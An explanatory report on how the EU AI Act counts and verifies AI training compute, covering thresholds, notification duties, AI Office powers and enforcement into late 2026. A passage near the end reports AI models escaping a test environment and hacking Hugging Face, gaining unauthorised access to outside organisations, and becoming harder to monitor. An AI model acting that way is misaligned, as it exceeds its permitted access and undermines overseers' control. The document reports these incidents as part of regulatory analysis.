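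Qureshi and colleagues compared ESM3's capabilities with the seven steps of a biological attack, which start with forming the intention and end with releasing the agent. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including design and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that no experiment backs them, and they cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world danger. The seven-step model also simplifies practical obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access.

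Their legal argument is stronger. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, which is a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold but ten times the 10^23 in the Commission's test for a general-purpose model. It fails that test because it does not generate language, at least if "language" means human language. Only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model, so lowering the systemic-risk threshold to 10^23 would still not cover ESM3.

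The Act is less clear than the guidelines. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data, as showing significant generality, and even the smallest ESM3 has 1.4 billion. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designating a model, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. Qureshi and colleagues therefore think the Commission could read "general-purpose" more broadly and designate ESM3 under the present law. They would prefer that it also revise the guidelines, which it can do alone. Amending the Act so that designation no longer depends on generality would be more robust but slower. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

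So far the language test has excluded few of the largest training runs from a compute account. Epoch AI looked for biology, audio and game-playing models above 10^25 FLOP and found none. If developers start to train such models at that scale, the account could omit some of those runs.

### Compute spent after training

Most compute used to run a model, known as inference, is also outside the count. Inference has become a way to improve results, since a model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once takes only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. The second model would be well below the threshold.

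Ansari also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to stay under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute for inference. The Commission's cumulative count covers much of the first three, at least when one company does all the work. It doesn't cover the fourth, because the extra operations happen each time someone uses the model.

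Inference can use a lot of compute. If a service used a 70-billion-parameter model to generate a trillion tokens a day, inference would take about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day. In 45 days, the total would match the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP needed to pre-train such a model on 15 trillion tokens, and in about 71 days it would reach 10^25 FLOP. None of this would appear in a notification. A regulator comparing the reported training compute with the capacity of a company's chips would find a large gap, and could not tell from the notifications whether the company had used the chips to serve customers or to train an undeclared model.

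### What a different line would cover

The 25 models on Epoch AI's list with numerical estimates of training compute total about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. The table shows how much of that total higher thresholds would still cover.

| Threshold | Models covered | Developers | Share of the 25 models' compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (current) | 25 | 12 | 100% |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 11 | 6 | 81% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 2 | 49% |

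Compute is so concentrated that raising the threshold would exclude a much larger share of models than of total FLOP. These shares depend heavily on individual estimates, though. Grok-3 alone accounts for 37% of the total, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4, the other model above 10^26 FLOP, is speculative enough that its true compute could be on either side of that line.

Raising the threshold to 3 × 10^25 FLOP would remove half the developers from the account, which has to show who holds the compute. A regulator that cares only about total FLOP could accept that loss. Raising it to 10^26 would also remove most of the Claude models released in 2026. A higher threshold would reduce the Commission's workload only for a few years, because the number of models above 10^26 will grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above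 that level by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending on investment, and over 200 by 2030.

A lower threshold would cover many more models but only modestly increase the recorded compute. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as above 10^25. Even if the 290 or so additional models averaged 10^24 FLOP each, they would add less than a quarter to the total in the table. The Commission would have far more providers to supervise, although it would learn about companies that might later train larger models.

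Part of the difficulty is that the same threshold determines both who must report and who bears the extra safety duties of Article 55. A company that wants relief from those duties has to ask for a higher threshold, and if it succeeds, its training compute also drops out of the notifications. Euratom, by contrast, gives small holders of nuclear material simpler rules but still counts what they hold.

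## What must developers report to the AI Office, and when?

A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP must send the Commission a notification containing one compute figure. The Act also requires the provider to record the model's training time, energy use and other details, but most of these stay in the provider's own files unless the AI Office asks for them.

### The steps in Article 52

The European Commission's *Article 52* page says a provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities or it "becomes known" that the model will have them. In practice, this means crossing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, because the Commission has not yet set any other test except the one for companies that heavily modify another provider's systemic-risk model.

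The provider must show in its notification that the model meets the condition. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks in particular for the compute estimate and a description of how the provider reached it, including any approximations. A provider that used the hardware method would presumably mention the number of chips, but the Commission does not ask for that number or the chips' location in the guidelines. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page, providers submit notifications through EU SEND, a platform for confidential documents.

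A provider that thinks its model poses no systemic risk can include arguments for this in its notification, but it bears the burden of proof. It can try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture and the number of parameters and training examples. A provider that contests the classification may therefore tell the Commission far more about its model than one that accepts it.

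Safety measures do not count as an argument for an exemption, because the Commission considers that a model still poses the risks its provider is mitigating. The Commission takes into account how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP should have a better chance of exemption than one at 10^26. It also compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Exemptions for models just above the threshold should therefore become easier to justify as the leading models improve, even if the threshold stays the same.

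If the Commission plans to reject the arguments, it first sends the provider a draft decision, and the provider can respond and see the case file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the systemic-risk duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can reverse its decision after such a change, or if the original information was misleading.

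If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model above the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and may fine the provider. The systemic-risk duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so failing to notify does not delay them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if, under the criteria in Annex XIII, its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. For these models, the duties start when the provider learns of the decision.

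A provider whose model the Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria can request a reassessment after six months if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider can ask again six months later. A provider whose model crossed the compute threshold has no such review under Article 52 and has to present its arguments with the notification.

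### When a provider knows it will cross the threshold

The earlier trigger matters because providers allocate compute in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 112 Notification of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Early notice is especially important for models that a provider plans to release openly, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release.

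Under the Commission's guidelines, providers estimate training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If a provider expects to cross 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the AI Office within two weeks. A provider that expected to stay below that threshold must notify the office if it later expects to cross it.

The guidelines do not specify when a provider "knows". Erben and colleagues compared six possible points. Three to twelve months before training, a company planning its infrastructure knows roughly how much compute it can get, but the estimate is very uncertain. Two to six weeks before training, small-scale experiments make the estimate more reliable, though the method may still change. At the end of training, the figure is final, but a regulator can no longer prepare for the run.

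The study recommends that providers notify the AI Office when they commit resources to pre-training. By then, a provider has settled the configuration and reserved the chips, but has not yet used most of the compute. The study is inconsistent about how early this is. Its comparison of six possible notification points puts this one between a few days and two weeks before training, while its summary recommends notification three to four weeks before.

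That difference matters for the largest clusters. Suppose a provider trains on 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP per second

The model would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 253,000 seconds, or just under three days. In the following two weeks, the cluster could add another 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the two-week notification period started only when the model crossed the threshold, the developer could notify the AI Office as late as day 17, after using 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

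If the two weeks start when a provider commits resources, the notification comes earlier, but it can still come after the model has reached the threshold. A provider that commits its chips two weeks before training would have to notify by the first day of the run. One that commits them three days before, and uses the full two weeks, would notify on day 11, when the cluster has already performed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The requirement to notify "without delay" should stop a provider from waiting that long, but neither the Article nor the guidelines define the phrase. The problem would not arise on a cluster of 10,000 chips, where the model would need 29 days to reach the threshold.

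This kind of delay does little harm when the aim is to supervise a model's release. Erben and colleagues estimate that a full training run typically takes two to six months, and testing usually follows, so the AI Office would still learn of the model well before customers could use it. The delay would matter more to an authority that wanted to know in real time what a cluster was being used for.

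Early notification also makes it harder for the provider to contest the classification, because it has to do so before the model exists. Erben and colleagues suggest that the provider could compare the planned model with existing ones of similar design. That may work for a conventional model, but a company with a new design would have little to compare it with.

Some training has no clear starting point, because a company that updates a model continuously never makes a single commitment of resources. Erben and colleagues propose that such a company notify the AI Office when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. They also want a clear standard for "reasonable certainty". The guidelines require notification only when a provider can "reasonably foresee" that crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", and they give no probability.

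An early figure is also a forecast, and the Act does not require the provider to correct it in a second notification. A company could notify a planned run of 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, extend it, and finish at 10^26 FLOP. The model would already be in the systemic-risk category, so the extra compute would not trigger another notification. Erben and colleagues proposed a more detailed submission at the end of training and another once the provider has finalised the model. The Commission's guidelines include neither, so a sum of the notifications would mix planned and actual compute.

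### The compute records that providers keep

Providers of general-purpose models do have to record the final figure in the technical documentation required by Annex XI of the Act. As Erben and colleagues quote the annex, this documentation includes the computational resources used for training, the training time, the design of the model and its known or estimated energy consumption. SpringLex's *Annex XI Technical documentation referred to in Article 53(1), point (a)* shows that the detail may vary with the "size and risk profile of the model".

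This duty covers many more models than the notification does, because it starts at about 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's indicative level for a general-purpose model. Free and open-source models that do not pose systemic risk are the main exception.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act, puts Annex XI's requirements into a *Model Documentation Form*. The form requires more compute data than the notification, but providers disclose this data only on request.

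| Record | Detail for the AI Office | How it reaches the Office |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a model above 10^25 FLOP | Two significant digits, with the method | Automatically, in the notification |
| Training compute of other general-purpose models | Two significant digits, with the method | On request |
| Training time | Calendar days, and chip-days for each type of chip | On request |
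| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours, or "N/A" if a supplier withholds the data needed | On request |
| Parameters and amount of training data | Two significant digits each | On request |
| Inference compute | FLOP for one sample task, with the hardware used | On request |

The chip-days figure is the form's closest equivalent to an entry in a compute account, because it links a model to physical hardware. One H100 running for a day at 40% utilisation performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP, so a model at the threshold would need about 290,000 chip-days. The form requires only one significant digit, so a provider could enter 300,000 for anything between 250,000 and 350,000 chip-days, or between 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at this utilisation.

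The architecture method needs the parameter count and the amount of data. Because the form also includes chip-days, a completed form contains most of the inputs for both ways of estimating training compute. It lacks the utilisation, and it has no field for the location or owner of the training chips. The inference entry covers a single benchmark task, so it does not depend on how many users a provider serves and does not help fill the large gap that inference leaves in an account.

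Companies that have signed the Code's transparency chapter must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after release, according to the *Transparency Chapter* text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The AI Office can therefore ask about a model long after its training. But each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and cover only what is strictly necessary for the Office's tasks at the time. The Office might therefore struggle to justify asking every provider for its chip-days just to build a general record of compute. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office made its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

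Developers also send the AI Office some other documents without being asked, though these mainly concern risk. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter must confirm a safety framework within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release. They send it unredacted to the AI Office within five business days, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. They also submit a report on the model's risks before release. All providers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents.

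### The missing public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, neither a list nor the number of notifications appears to be public. The Commission's page on Article 52 links to the guidelines but not to a list, and its page for providers has instructions for submitting a notification but no count of notifications received.

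In September 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, the Commission also would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the German technology site heise.

Trade secrets could explain why the Commission would withhold a compute figure or an unreleased model's name, but they are a weaker reason for withholding the names of models already on sale. Article 52 sets no date for the first list, so the Commission may not have finished it. Until the Commission publishes it, outsiders cannot compare it with Epoch AI's estimates to look for models whose providers failed to notify.

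A list would also show what the Commission regards as one model. Several products built on the same pre-training run could share one notification, so counting product names could overestimate the number of notifications.

### Who has signed, and how open they have been

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, published in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and no Chinese company was on the list. Meta had refused to sign, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported.

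A company that refuses to sign the Code must still notify, keep the Annex XI records and tell the AI Office how it complies with the Act, for instance by comparing its measures with those in the Code. The Commission has warned non-signatories that they may get more requests for information, because it will know less about what they do.

Signing has not made every company forthcoming either. In March 2026, an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had shared information readily while larger ones had hesitated (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The larger providers are the most likely to have models above 10^25 FLOP. But the official was speaking before the Office could fine providers, and about information in general, including the training-data summaries that the Act requires them to publish.

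Those summaries give outsiders some indirect evidence about compliance. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, searched for them when enforcement began. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports 39 summaries and about 20 models without a required summary, not counting older models with a later deadline. The group gave most of the summaries it graded a C for transparency. It often could not tell which models a summary covered. It found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

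The group found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. It found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, although all of them had recently released models. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 model reportedly rivals the larger American models, had not published a summary either.

Chinese companies may still have notified the Commission. The summary is a separate duty that also applies to models far below 10^25 FLOP, and notifications are confidential, so a company could have sent one without anyone outside the Commission knowing. But outsiders can notice a missing summary much more easily than a missing notification, so a company that doesn't publish the summary has little reason to take more care over notifying. For now, it would be unwise to assume that the notifications cover the Chinese models in use in Europe.

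### Older models and models outside the EU market

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. Providers that were already training or planning a systemic-risk model on that date, for later release, had two weeks to notify the Commission, which could not fine them for another year. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, during that year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet met all their commitments as acting in good faith.

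Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above the threshold ends in mid-2025, so most or all of those that are on the EU market fall into this group. The Commission may therefore have no notification yet for GPT-4, Grok-3 or Claude Opus 4, whose estimated compute makes up much of the known total.

The extension covers an older model throughout its lifecycle, including the provider's later work on it. A version released in 2026 could therefore have until August 2027 if its base model came out before August 2025. The extension does not cover a new pre-training run.

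The notifications will always omit models that never reach the EU market, even if they are trained on chips in the EU. A company that trains a model in Texas and sells it in Europe has to notify the AI Office, but one that trains a model in Finland and sells it only in Asia does not.

A developer can also explicitly exclude the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, that company becomes the provider. It would have to notify the AI Office of a model it did not train, and might have to estimate the training compute from what the developer has published.

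Models that a company uses only internally are harder to classify. The Commission considers a model to be on the market if the company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that stays in the research laboratory falls outside this definition. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, keeps it in-house, and uses its outputs to train a smaller, distilled model that it sells in Europe. The compute used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller one. The Commission could argue that the larger model was essential to the product, but its guidelines do not address the case. If the company disagreed with that argument and the smaller model stayed below 10^25 FLOP, the company would not notify the Commission of either model.

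## What information and access can the AI Office demand?

Since 2 August 2026, providers have risked a fine if they ignore an AI Office request for their records. Article 88 of the AI Act makes the Commission solely responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose AI models, so developers deal with the AI Office rather than 27 national authorities.

The Office still prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If these are not enough, it may use its formal powers to request information (Article 91), evaluate the model (Article 92) and demand corrective measures (Article 93). The Commission can fine providers that break the rules or refuse to cooperate (Article 101).

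### Complaints and alerts

The AI Office can act on its own initiative or when outsiders prompt it. Under Article 89, a company that builds a product on another company's model can complain if it thinks the model's provider has broken the rules. 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that such complaints can concern technical documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. Companies that build on a model usually see only its interface and documentation, so they are unlikely to know much about the chips that trained it.

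People who work with the developers may know more. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential whistleblower tool for them. A technician at a rented data centre could perhaps use it.

The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the Office, can send the Commission a formal alert under Article 90 if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel could therefore report a model whose provider hasn't notified the Commission if, for example, an estimate like Epoch AI's suggests that its training compute crossed 10^25 FLOP. An alert needs a simple majority and must include the relevant facts and a justification, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel can also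 ask the Commission to request information from a provider if a third of its members (20) support doing so.

### Requests for information

*Article 91*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documentation that the Act already requires, including the compute records in Annex XI, and for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies. The Commission sets the deadline for a reply, and the Article contains no minimum or maximum. A provider's lawyers may answer for it, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is wrong.

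How much a request could reveal about compute depends on what the Office needs to establish. Suppose a provider records 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model and does not notify the Office. If the true figure were 12% higher, the model would be over the threshold, so the Office could justify asking for chip-days, cloud invoices and the logs of the training run. A provider that has already notified the Office of a model at 4 × 10^25 FLOP could object that such details make no difference, because the model has the extra duties either way. The Office could reply that it is checking whether the notification was accurate. Neither checking the threshold nor checking a notification would justify asking for a list of all the company's chips.

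The AI Office will find it harder to demand information about older models, because a provider could argue that there is no compliance to assess until the extension for those models ends in August 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to confirm which of their models the Office can already enforce the rules against.

### Evaluations

If a provider's answers are not enough to judge whether it complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Act mentions access to source code and access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let other software send requests to a model.

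The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more detailed. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The table lists the kinds of access the regulation mentions. The regulation does not discuss compute, so the right-hand column is an estimate of what each kind of access would probably reveal about compute.

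| Access the Commission can demand | What it would probably reveal about compute |
|---|---|
| APIs | Very little, since they show only how the model behaves |
| Source code | The training method and number format, if it includes the training software |
| Model weights, the values of the parameters | The number of parameters, which the architecture method needs |
| Infrastructure used for hosting the model | The type and number of chips that hold or run it |
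| The system's internal state during use, which evaluators may also modify | Very little |
| Everything the provider's employees can reach | Possibly training logs and records of chip use |

The Commission can demand forms of access beyond those listed, but the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. It specifies the access in a formal decision with a deadline. It can set a minimum speed and capacity, and the provider must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation.

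The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would track the evaluators, because a provider that could see which tests they ran could prepare its models for them. This power covers only logs of the Commission's own access, so a provider can't use it to justify no longer recording its training runs.

Under another provision, the Commission decides how and for how long providers share information in real time or close to it. A live feed of chip use would be valuable for a compute account. The Commission would still need a reason under Article 91 or 92 to demand one, because this provision covers only the means of sending information.

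The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It may need them, since only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission can choose members of the scientific panel directly or recruit others through an open call. To judge their independence, it considers shared ownership, management and staff, as well as contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. A provider can object to an expert who lacks independence or the necessary expertise.

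These rules may leave few candidates. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) warned in May that few people were qualified to assess the most advanced models, and some of them will have worked for the companies that develop such models.

### Corrective measures and fines

Under Article 93, the AI Office can require a provider to meet its obligations, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it. In the most extreme case, the Office can require the provider to restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

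The Office can first hold a structured dialogue in which the provider offers commitments, and the Commission can make these legally binding. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation without a finding against them by promising to change their behaviour. A provider could in principle commit to regular compute reports, but the reports would have to address a systemic risk, and the Commission could not extend the commitment to other companies.

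In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation allows this when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and a first assessment of the evidence suggests that a provider has broken the Act. The measures can include keeping a model off the market. A provider might challenge them in court, because the Act does not mention interim measures against model providers. The Commission based the regulation on its powers to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and fines, and those powers may not extend to creating a new kind of order.

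Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, and would be 30% of turnover for a company with a turnover of €50 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

The same maximum fine applies whether a provider breaks its obligations, ignores a request for information, gives a misleading answer, refuses access to a model or disobeys a corrective measure. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but Article 101 has no such tier.) A false compute figure in reply to a request could therefore cost a provider as much as failing to notify.

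Providers also have procedural rights. Article 94 gives them the safeguards of EU product-safety law, under which a company normally has at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts against it. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages plus annexes. The provider can also see the Commission's file, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the documents without redactions as long as they do not show them to the provider.

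The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, normally up to a total of ten years. Signatories of the Code of Practice must keep their model documentation for about ten years.

### Cloud companies, chip sellers and training clusters

All of these powers bind the provider of a model, wherever the provider is based. A cloud company, chip seller or data-centre owner that does not provide a general-purpose AI model has no duty to answer a request under Article 91, and the Commission cannot fine it under Article 101. This seriously limits a compute account, because these companies often know best how many chips exist and who uses them.

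Article 91 gives the AI Office no power to request information directly from a provider's compute supplier. The Office can partly make up for this by asking the provider for its contracts, invoices and usage records. But a provider that rents its chips may not know their utilisation, or even which building they are in. It can only hand over what it has or can get, so the Office may still lack information if the supplier refuses to share it.

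Some cloud companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also develop models. The Office can question them about those models, but probably not about their customers. Article 91 refers to the provider "of the general-purpose AI model concerned" and to that provider's own compliance. If a start-up trains a model on Amazon's chips, the start-up is the provider, and Amazon's duties for its own models would give the Office little basis for asking Amazon how many chips the start-up used.

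A cloud company could still volunteer the information. The implementing regulation covers documents that third parties supply voluntarily and protects their business secrets. But confidentiality clauses in the company's contracts with its customers might prevent it from sharing the information.

The AI Office's access to the provider's own hardware depends largely on the meaning of "infrastructure used for hosting the general-purpose AI model". Hosting ordinarily means storing a finished model and running it for users, but there are good arguments that it also covers training clusters while training is under way. The chips hold the model's parameters throughout the run, and the provider's engineers can normally see which chips the run is using. The Commission can demand the same level of access as those engineers.

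The Commission's view of the Act also supports this reading. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission as saying that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run. Providers of systemic-risk models must also secure the models' physical infrastructure, and the Office could hardly check this during training without access to the cluster.

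The case for access to the training cluster is weaker once training ends. If the provider moves the model to other machines and uses the cluster for something else, the cluster no longer hosts that model. The Commission could still ask for records of the earlier run, but Article 92 gives it access only to the model under evaluation, and an implementing regulation cannot extend that access.

Suppose a company trains a model on one cluster, runs it for customers on a second, and uses a third for unrelated research. An evaluation of the model could cover the second cluster, and probably the first while training continues. It would not cover the third, even though an undeclared model could be in training there. The access is technical and does not include a right to enter the company's premises.

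### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline a simple request and risks a fine only for a misleading answer, but the AI Act also allows fines for not answering. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models also got questions about Article 55. Mätzler thinks the Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, which would include the compute threshold.

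More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026), which draws on Euractiv's reporting, distinguishes copyright requests to more than 30 companies from security requests to selected developers of the most advanced models.

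The security requests covered how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, and how they would prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. They also covered what access outside evaluators get, whether developers follow the evaluators' recommendations, and how developers monitor models after release. No public account of the requests mentions training compute. The question about physical infrastructure comes closest to the information needed for compute accounting, because a detailed answer might identify the data centres that hold a model.

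It is unclear which of the leading developers got these questions. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the Commission left some out because it was already in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen, citing the news service Agence Europe, reports that the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. OpenAI and Anthropic were in contact with the Commission, so they may not have been among the first recipients.

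They had received their own requests by October, after a series of incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post. According to Soares, the Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on a May incident involving RubyGems, a software repository.

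dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. They had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, who cites Euronews. The scientific panel also held a special meeting that day about models escaping control, as the European Commission records. In November, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

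The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises this uncertainty. Stan wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (August 2026) that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

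The same dispute affects compute, because if the Act did not apply to a model until its release, the AI Office could not ask about a training run in progress. The duty to notify is a strong argument against that reading, since it can require a provider to contact the Commission before training starts. The argument is weaker for a model that a company never intends to sell.

By 6 December 2026, enforcement had not gone beyond requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not appear to have ordered an Article 92 evaluation or fined any provider. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been testing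 Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September, but nothing suggests that this testing is being done under the AI Act.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They noted that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including those about compute.

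## How could a reported compute figure be checked?

If a provider declares a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the AI Office knows which company and training run to examine, and has to find out whether the figure is too low. If the provider declares nothing, the Office first has to discover that a run took place. Erben and colleagues treat these as separate problems, and most ways of checking a declared run don't help much in finding an undeclared one.

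Ansari shows that regulators rely on self-reported figures and rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms by how ready they were in April 2026. The table gives the ratings for those most relevant to a compute figure. "Near-term" means a mechanism still needs engineering but no fundamental research.

| Mechanism | Data it needs | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Chip-hours, chip types and network layout, from billing and monitoring systems | Deployable now |
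| Power monitoring | Electricity readings from the data centre | Deployable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work |
| Workload classification | Power, network and chip-activity data | Deployable now if the operator cooperates, near-term if it does not |
| Customer identity checks | Names, owners and stated purposes of large cloud customers | Near-term |
| Chip registry | An identifier and an ownership history for each chip | Near-term |
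| Proof of training | Saved checkpoints, training data and code | Needs research and development |
| Metering on the chip | A tamper-resistant count of operations | Needs research and development |

### Comparing estimates

The easiest check uses records that providers already have to keep. The AI Office can ask for the inputs to both the hardware and the architecture estimates and see whether the results agree. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible and suggest adding a third estimate, based on the energy used in training. A provider that wanted to understate its compute would then have to falsify its chip-days, parameter count, training data and energy use consistently.

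However, this check is coarse. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, and the study's example of an implausible gap is more than tenfold. By that standard, a provider could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP from its architecture and 5 × 10^25 from its hardware without looking dishonest, even though only the first figure is below the threshold. In practice, a much smaller gap should be enough for the Office to ask for the logs of the run. But the provider also supplies the logs, so carefully forged ones could pass.

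Outsiders can avoid this dependence by estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, since more compute tends to improve performance in a predictable way. Erben and colleagues suggest using such estimates to spot-check models that providers report to be far below the threshold.

Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model with an estimate between 4.5 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP could be on either side of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The estimates would also overstate the compute used by an efficient developer. Outside estimates can therefore expose a reported figure that is far too low, but they cannot settle a dispute about a model near the threshold.

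### Cloud bills and job logs

If a provider rents its chips, the AI Office could check the reported figure against the provider's bills, and the cloud company has its own copies. If the bills showed 10,000 H100s running for 29 days, that would be 6.96 million chip-hours. Working with 16-bit numbers, the chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25 at 40% utilisation. A report of only 10^24 FLOP would imply 4% utilisation, and the AI Office could ask what else the chips had been used for.

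Monitoring data can narrow the range. According to Erben and colleagues, cloud companies can see how many chips a customer has, how fast the network between them is and how much data passes through it. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks would suggest a large training run. Ansari reports that software using such data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though the operators were not trying to disguise it.

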